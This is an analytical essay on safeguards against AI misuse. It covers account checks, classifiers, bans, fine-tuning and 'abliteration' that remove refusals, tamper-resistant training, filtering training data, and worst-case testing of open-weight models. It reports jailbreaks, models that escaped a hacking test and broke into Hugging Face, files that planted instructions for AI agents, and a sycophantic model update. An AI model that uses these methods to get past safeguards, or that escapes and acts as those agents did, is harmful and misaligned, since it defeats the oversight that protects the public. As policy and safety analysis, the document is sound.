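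The group first needs an account. Providers commonly ask for an email address, a phone number or a payment card, and some refuse customers from certain countries. They may apply stricter checks for sensitive features, as in vetted access. Ordinary sign-up checks rarely stop anyone determined. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. Covert propagandists in China used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get round a regional block on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

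Some people misuse an API without signing up, by stealing a customer's key. A key is a secret string of characters that the customer's program sends with every request to identify itself. Customers sometimes leave keys in published code or apps, where thieves search for them. The provider bills the customer for the thief's requests, which look as if they came from a legitimate business. Checking identities at sign-up doesn't prevent this, because the thief is using the account of a customer who passed the check honestly.

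Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send in a given period. They slow down someone who is trying hundreds of wordings to find one that works, but do much less against someone with many accounts. The three developers obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per fraudulent account, which is fewer than many honest business customers send.

An input classifier then screens the request itself. Anthropic has published a detailed list of what it wants the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its June 2026 model, to block. They should always block requests for ransomware and allow ordinary debugging. The difficult requests are those that both attackers and defenders make. For example, a tester hired to break into a company's network may need an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), and a criminal could ask for one in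 the same words. Anthropic blocks such requests for everyone on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit them to people it knows are legitimate.

Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. It calls this a safety margin. Even without this margin, most of the requests a classifier flags may be harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. A provider might be willing to block them all, but it could hardly ban every customer who triggered the classifier once.

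### The model's answer

If a request gets through, the model may still refuse it. When one group of propagandists asked OpenAI's models to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, the models refused. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes another case, in which ChatGPT would not help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

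A refusal stops one request, but the user may then try a milder version. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, he switched to stories with anonymous sources.

An output classifier checks what the model has written, so it can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. But some misuse involves nothing suspicious in either. For example, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps that it advertised as having only human users. Its instructions to the model read like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation showed that the studio was deceiving its customers for money.

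### Reviewing use and closing accounts

Investigators can sometimes recognise a pattern that no single message reveals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes someone who asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request was ordinary, but together they showed an attempt to get goods to Russian military customers despite trade controls.

Anthropic finds suspicious activity through automated tools, its own enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. Its investigators work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the other safeguards. Providers can also warn each other, which matters because misusers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so each provider may see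 only part of it, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

### What a ban is worth

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether a provider detects failed attempts. Suppose each harmful attempt succeeds with chance *p*, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with chance *q*. On any attempt, the user may succeed, with chance *p*, or fail and lose the account, with chance (1 − *p*)*q*. Otherwise the user can try again. The chance of succeeding before a ban is therefore:

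*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*) = *p* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

If *p* is 2% and *q* is 20%, the user has a 9% chance of success. If the provider never bans anyone, *q* is zero and the chance rises to 100%, because a user who can keep trying will eventually succeed. Without bans, fifty attempts would give the user a 64% chance. Halving *p* to 1% would cut the 9% chance to about 5%, and so would doubling *q* to 40%, so in this example catching twice as many failures helps the provider about as much as making the model twice as hard to misuse.

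Extra accounts undo much of the benefit. With ten fresh accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to 62%. A user who kept opening accounts would need about 11 on average to succeed once. These would cost about $54 in total if each account cost $5 to set up, or $5,400 if each needed a convincing new identity that cost $500.

These figures hold only if attempts are independent and a new account has no visible link to the banned ones. In practice, users learn from their failures, which raises *p*, and a trick that worked once will probably work again until the provider blocks it. Providers can also close a new account before it is used much if it shares a payment card or network address with a banned one, so ten accounts no longer give ten full chances. Identity checks help mainly by making new accounts harder to get and easier to link to banned ones. Without them, a banned user loses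 little more than the time it takes to sign up again.

The formula also covers misuse only up to the first success. That is enough when a user needs one dangerous answer, but a fraudster may need hundreds of usable emails, and then a ban is still useful after the first few attempts succeed.

### Misuse that providers reported in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company selected the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical. The table shows seven of them and one case from OpenAI's June report.

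| Who used the model | What they used it for | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters | Breaking into companies and stealing data for extortion | They used one stolen API key for about three weeks |
| A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone | Attacks on European political parties, media and think tanks | A month on stolen keys, with access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
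| A platform that gave virologists covert access to AI | A grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Classifiers blocked the requests, but the platform regained access within days of a ban |
| A researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve | Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Thousands of messages over several weeks, all with weaker models |
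| A Chinese app studio | Playing invented people on more than 20 dating apps | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| A French advertising agency | Writing for about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles, most with little sign of real readers |
| A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic | Scripts and management for a radio station | Daily broadcasts, which local news outlets repeated |
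| A social media team, probably at a private Chinese company (OpenAI) | Posts blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills | Posts on X that drew little or no response |

Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Their work might not count as misuse under NIST's definition, which requires deliberate harm, although both scientists used hidden routes to reach models that Anthropic did not offer in their countries.

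The companies explain only some of the detections. A blocked grant application led Anthropic to the virology platform, and a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence, led it to the radio station. Most of the case reports omit the time between the first misuse and the ban, so outsiders can't work out a typical delay. The clearest figures, the three weeks and the month, both come from cases involving stolen keys. The hacktivist rotated between keys to blend his traffic in with their owners'.

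Bans often caused only a short interruption. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to distil its abilities. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran a fake dating agency to defraud young Indonesian men, partly with ChatGPT and partly with an automated chatbot. OpenAI banned the network's accounts, which removed its access to a useful tool.

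These reports cover only misuse that providers noticed and chose to publish, so a long list could mean that a service attracts many criminals or that it has good investigators. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one distillation case, which is encouraging, but Fable was available for only about two months of the period. The bird flu case is better evidence that safeguards can limit harm even when they don't keep a user out. Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked the work on its stronger models, so the researcher used older or smaller ones that gave mostly clerical help.

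### Repair and withdrawal: June 2026

Providers can change a hosted model's safeguards after release, or stop serving the model. Anthropic did both in June 2026. It had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with the less restricted Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws that its classifiers should have stopped it from reporting. Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit one of the flaws.

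The US government learned of the findings and, on 12 June, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled the models late that evening. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off all users. Better identity checks might have let it keep serving Americans.

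Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. With it, the service also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

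The withdrawal ended everyone's access almost at once, including access through the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. It is less clear that this prevented any harm. When Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other companies, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the marginal risk of the bypass was small. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a lot at stake in the dispute, but the government did let the model return with a better classifier and no reduction in its abilities.

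Critics objected to how the government made the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing system and suggested that an older feud with Anthropic was part of the motive. Months later, the government still had not published rules that could be used to test that suspicion. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) described the government's approach as de facto licensing and noted that it had not released its framework for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

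Nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. Like marginal risk, the score depends on what attackers can already do without the model. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before any other tool did would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

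The best hosted safeguards now perform well in testing. According to Anthropic, government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". By the end of June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. This is a considerable improvement on the leading models of mid-2025, whose safeguards persistent attackers could often bypass. Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

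Strong results in one field may also be weak evidence about another. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud without malicious software, so the criminal group with its password emails would have to get past other safeguards, which may be weaker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned in 2025 that few techniques existed for judging whether safeguards were adequate under real-world conditions.

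### Fine-tuning through an API

A provider that offers fine-tuning gives up some of this control, because customers can train away the model's refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They needed as few as ten training examples and less than $0.20. They also compromised the safety training of Llama 2, an open-weight model.

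This kind of fine-tuning raises *p* in the ban calculation. If 30% of harmful attempts succeeded with the customised model, a user with one account and the same 20% risk of a ban would have a 68% chance of success instead of 9%. The model has become more like an open one, because the user has removed the safeguards inside it.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the provider still controls the safeguards outside the model. It can screen the training examples, test the customised version before the customer uses it, run the usual classifiers around it and delete it if something goes wrong. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model faces none of these checks. *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (Titus and Langevin, 2024) quotes with approval a similar distinction in NIST's first draft guidance, which warns that API fine-tuning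 can limit a developer's options for preventing jailbreaks, whereas sharing the weights can limit its options for monitoring and responding to misuse.

Providers can use logs, classifiers and bans to limit misuse of a closed model even after fine-tuning has stripped its refusals. Gomes is right that fine-tuning can strip refusals from closed models too, but understates how much these controls can do when arguing that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental weakness untouched. To keep most of the benefit of fine-tuning, a provider could offer it only to customers it has checked, or leave it out for its most dangerous models.

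### What the controls cost

A provider can only review usage over time if it keeps what customers send and sometimes lets staff read it. That material may include medical questions, company secrets or unpublished research. In the biology cases, Anthropic examined the grant applications and progress reports of working scientists. Some business customers use services with "zero data retention", where the provider does not store the content of their requests. The virology platform used such a service to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biological abilities requires some data retention, so customers with good reasons for secrecy may have to choose between privacy and the strongest models. Gomes adds that governments without their own AI industry may also be sending citizens' data to a foreign company when they use an API.

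Customers also have to trust that the provider is serving the model they asked for. Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, accuses it of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers believed that Moonshot's Kimi model was answering. Some of the requests contained sensitive information. An ordinary user would have had little chance of noticing. Even an honest provider may have to withdraw a model without notice, as Anthropic did in June.

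Safeguards can also hinder the people they should protect. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models over commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own computers. AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending any of the stolen passwords or keys in the data outside the company.

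Hugging Face did not name the providers that refused its requests. Anthropic lists analysing logs and taking malicious software apart as harmless tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should allow, so at least by that standard the refusals were mistakes. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

There was no human attacker. OpenAI (2026) traced the break-in to its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and looked for the answers on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had run the test without the classifiers that protect its public service, so the models were not subject to the kind of safeguards that blocked the attack's investigators.

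OpenAI afterwards gave Hugging Face vetted access to its models for cybersecurity work. This should reduce mistaken refusals, but a company that applies during an attack may not get approval in time. SANS, a security training organisation, advises defenders to test a capable open-weight model before they need one. This advice depends on developers continuing to publish such models, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on them.

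## Open weights: what the developer gives up

Hugging Face could investigate its break-in with GLM-5.2 because no provider stood between its staff and the model. A criminal who downloads the same files has the same freedom. The argument that publishing weights raises misuse risk has five premises:

1. Users can switch off the filters around a downloaded model.
2. They can train away the refusals inside it.
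3. The developer cannot see what they do with it.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.
5. One skilled person can alter a copy and share it with many unskilled people.

Marginal risk also depends on what the model can do, so the argument is much stronger for a model that can break into computers than for one that can only summarise emails.

### Filters and refusals

Removing a filter takes no skill, because the user can simply not run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls filters "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model.

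Filters that developers publish alongside open weights mostly prevent accidents and casual misuse. Casper and colleagues agree that they can be very valuable, and most users have no reason to leave them out. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on an open model, for example, wants to avoid harmful outputs. But someone who downloads a model to escape a provider's filters is unlikely to install another set.

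The tendency to refuse is part of the weights, so removing it takes more work. One method is to fine-tune the model until it complies. OpenAI did this to its open-weight model, gpt-oss, by rewarding it for answering unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.

Another method is to edit the model's internal workings. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model could determine whether it refused a request. Removing that part made models much more likely to answer. People now share models altered this way under the label "abliterated", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a report for the news site Transformer.

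Removing safeguards can be cheap even for a very large model. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

Closed models can lose their refusals too, as the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment showed, but their providers still have the outer filters. A better objection is that removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a removal tool, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". A model that can't find a flaw in a web browser still won't find one without its refusals. Refusals therefore matter most in highly capable models, where they may be the last obstacle between a user and a working attack.

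### Use that nobody sees

When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer cannot review logs or close the user's account. Applying the calculation for hosted models to this case sets the chance of a ban to zero, so a persistent user eventually succeeds.

Open weights can also help people attack closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious users may study an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. Such weaknesses are harder to find through an API, where the provider can notice someone probing.

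A provider can put a watermark or another provenance mark on everything its service generates, but someone who runs a model locally can leave the marks out. Tse and colleagues point out that this makes AI-generated disinformation harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise and for investigators to trace.

API providers see customers' requests but often not what customers do with the answers, and some customers use services that store no content. Providers still see much more than developers of open-weight models do, since every case in Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse reports began with activity on an account that the company could examine.

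Another objection is that the predicted harm hasn't appeared. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, observed on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. According to *GLM-5.3*, a post on the Donweb company blog, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. A sudden wave of easy attacks would probably have attracted attention, which gives his view some support. But misuse of text models leaves few traces, and a month is a short time to plan, carry out and investigate a serious break-in.

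### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

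A smaller case shows how files can outlive a takedown. In November 2026 Malspark, a security site, described five sets of malicious model files on Hugging Face. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face disabled all five, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 29 November that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models, where the page showed 173 downloads. People who had already downloaded the files still had them. Hardly anyone except the attacker wanted these files to stay online, whereas a dangerous model that was also popular would have many fans willing to repost it.

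Being unable to recall a model matters less if the model soon becomes obsolete. Few attackers in 2028 will want a hacking model from 2025 if they can get a better one, and by then software companies will have fixed many of the flaws it could find. This argument is reasonable for hacking but weaker for biology, because nobody can protect the human body against a pathogen the way a company patches software.

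Withdrawing a dangerous closed model may not help for long either, because people may be able to download a similar open model within a few months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released only four to seven months earlier.

### Altered copies on hosting sites

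The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves. They don't need the skill if someone else shares an altered copy. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. Stokel-Walker found that many were still there in November.

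That number measures how easy altered models are to find, but not how often people misuse them. Some of the models may be near-duplicates, and many are probably too weak to be dangerous. But some creators openly advertise their models for use in attacks. The creators of one altered version of GLM-5.3 claimed that in their tests it generated working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what a victim types).

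Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had named as a tool for offensive hacking. It left up another altered version by the same uploader, who reported that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed only one. A rule about what a model is designed for is hard to enforce because an uploader can keep the same weights and write a more innocent description.

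Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from making altered models freely available to everyone. The difference could be large. In an invented example, 1,000 people want help that an open model would refuse to give. Ten of them know how to remove its refusals, 400 have a computer that can run a small model, and five can pay for the hardware to run a very large one. If nobody shares an altered copy, at most ten people can use the small model without refusals. Once someone shares one, 400 can. At most five can use the very large model without refusals, even if an altered copy is shared.

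The hardware cost is the best objection to the fifth premise. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because few others can run or fine-tune them. The estimated cost of the chips for GLM-5.3 is $224,000, or about $96,000 if the model has the 320 billion parameters that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Either sum would deter an amateur with little money.

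But people can rent chips by the hour, and one person with the right hardware can sell access to an altered model. In the example, this would make the very large model available again to anyone who could pay a small fee. Small models also improve over time, so a model that runs on a laptop may later have an ability that today needs a room full of equipment.

Another obstacle for unskilled users is that they have to trust whoever altered the model. At least four of the five malicious uploads in the November case had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. Anyone who downloaded one to use in an attack might have become a victim themselves.

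### Can a safeguard survive release?

If safeguards could survive fine-tuning, the second premise would fail and the fifth would be much weaker. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make doing so too burdensome for most attackers. Researchers often measure this burden by the number of fine-tuning steps required. In each step, an algorithm shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights.

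In tamper-resistant training, the developer uses an algorithm to try to bring back the model's dangerous behaviour before release, for instance by fine-tuning the model or disturbing its internal signals. The developer then adjusts the weights so that this attack works less well, and repeats the process many times.

Unlearning targets the dangerous knowledge itself. In circuit-breaking, for example, the developer trains the model to process harmless text as before, but to turn harmful text into internal patterns unrelated to the original ones. The model then has trouble using what it knows about the harmful subject.

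Neither approach has lasted long against a hostile user. According to *Deep Ignorance*, most existing methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, and attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred. The study left out one well-known tamper-resistant method, partly because earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. It also found that circuit-breaking quickly stopped working when a model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, without any attempt to restore dangerous knowledge.

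A likely reason is that these methods hide knowledge more than they remove it. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain, so a little more training can bring them back.

### Filtering text before training

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether a model resists tampering for longer if it never learns the dangerous material. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

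Another language model first picked out key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program then searched all the training text for these terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of them to need a closer look. The strict version of the filter removed all the rest. A milder version, used for the final stage of training, sent the rest to a classifier that could keep documents about harmless biology. The two-stage process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

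To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a relatively harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Many were too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model could not compare the options.

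The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and their general abilities were not noticeably worse. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning on the same 24,453 documents, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the earlier kinds of safeguard.

This is a large improvement, but the attack would cost only about $100, since it took roughly 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips that rent for about $3 per hour each. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, because the collection that included their biology documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. A novice would struggle to assemble similar data, but a government weapons programme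 might already have it.

Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the models the missing information. They used another AI model to help write 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the summary was in the prompt. A user could do much the same by connecting a model to a search engine. The model might then add little, since the user could read the search results directly, but a capable model could still explain them or combine several sources.

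Adding circuit-breaking solved this problem, because the model then had trouble using the summary. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

The researchers tried to go further by training models on deliberately false documents about biological threats. This didn't reliably help, and it often raised the models' scores on the questions it was meant to make harder. They suspect the false documents familiarised the models with biology enough to help them guess.

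It is unclear how well filtering would work on a leading model. The experiment used small, text-only models that were not competitive even for their size, and it tested them with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. The company cut several biology-related datasets by about half, but the model performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model whose training data had not been cut in the same way. The remaining half may have been enough for the model to learn from. Filtering may also be less useful against hacking, because the same knowledge helps people attack software and repair it.

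### Worst-case testing: gpt-oss

If people can remove a model's built-in safeguards, testing its refusals reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a more useful test, which OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Acting as the attacker, the company fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, trying to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

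OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, a good supply of training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an attacker could not build an equally capable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on an existing one. OpenAI first removed the model's refusals, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. For biology, OpenAI let the model browse the web and trained it partly on finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory instructions. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

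The company compared the result with its own closed model o3 and, for biology, with three open-weight models from Chinese developers. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to simulate the access of an attacker who had found a way around its safeguards.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
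| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems with unpublished laboratory methods | Worse | Better than all three |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

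Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in hacking. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding the web browser. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. The model mostly failed for mundane reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded from these results that even the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

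The test was much better than checking whether the model refuses harmful requests, but it couldn't establish the worst case. Another attacker might have better data or a better method. OpenAI's training puzzles included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the company didn't try adding back the dangerous documents it had filtered out. A government could also spend far more than the imagined attacker. The test covered only biology and hacking, so it doesn't show how much gpt-oss might help with fraud.

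The results will also become outdated as people find better ways to fine-tune gpt-oss and build better tools around it, even though the released weights stay the same.

No developer of an open-weight model seems to have published an equally detailed test of a 2026 model. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before release. But the public accounts of Z.ai's tests of GLM-5.3 don't describe a comparable attempt to make the model as dangerous as possible.

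Outsiders have filled part of the gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release, and found its safeguards and security mixed. Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed, and the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. These studies help people prepare for a model that is already public, but they come too late to affect the decision to release it.

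### What people need the weights for

Many people can get what they need from AI through an API. The case for open weights rests on what an API cannot offer, or offers only if the provider allows it.

Open models can protect privacy, because a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. People can also use them where there is no reliable internet connection. Vonk, who often argues for running models locally, values them because nobody can take them away, raise their price or quietly change them. That would probably appeal to customers who lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, but it also means that a developer cannot recall a dangerous model.

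Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside. Arditi and his colleagues could not have found the mechanism behind refusals by sending questions to a chatbot. Their discovery made refusals easier to remove, but it also showed developers how fragile their safety training was. *Deep Ignorance* published its models so that others could examine how filtering affects them, but kept the filtered-out text private.

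Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims without asking permission. Anthropic was able to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards and report the results even though Z.ai, a competitor, had little reason to invite the test. An auditor of a closed model normally depends on the company for access. Developers could give the weights to selected auditors under contract, which would preserve some of this benefit with less risk of misuse, but developers would then decide who audits them.

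Defenders can use open models when hosted ones refuse to help or when the data is too sensitive to share. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion, and its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) draws on that investigation to describe in detail how the intruding agent got in and moved between systems. Other companies can use that account to look for similar activity on their own networks.

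Some defenders also want models that do not refuse requests. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Woodward accepts that these models can help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that their benefits outweigh the risks. Arditi would like people to be able to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. For open-weight models, that would require safeguards that survive customisation, which researchers have so far only partly achieved.

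## Text and code: hacking, biology and fraud

The danger of a language model without safeguards is limited by how useful its answers are. Text and code rarely do harm by themselves. If a chatbot writes malware, an attacker still has to get it onto a victim's computer and find a way to profit, and either step can fail.

The same answer can also help both sides. A program that demonstrates a flaw in a web browser would help a criminal break in, but the browser's maker may need it to check that a repair works. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders have some advantages, since they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before they release it. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI is less hopeful, pointing out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,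 it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. They may both be right, since a browser company can repair its software much faster than a hospital can replace old equipment.

AI agents run commands and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so people have less to do to turn a model's output into harm. An agent with access to a network can perform the break-in itself. This takes a very capable model, because small error rates add up over a long attack. An agent that cannot recover from mistakes and gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 19% of its 32-step attacks. At 99% per step, it will finish 72%.

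A criminal who wants this ability without a provider monitoring them has to wait until an open-weight model has it. That delay matters a great deal for hacking but much less for fraud.

### How far behind are open models?

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the hacking skills of open and closed models in July 2026. It used two types of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, while the eight hardest were meant for people with more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task.

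On these tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other type of test was a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

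From these results, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. An attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt, though this helps only if V4-Pro sometimes gets past the point where it usually fails.

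AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't adapt them or its tools to get the best results. It treats the ranges, which are simulated networks, as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used fewer ranges than tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled on a range lacked hacking skill or had trouble following a long plan. The ranges had no staff looking for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company.

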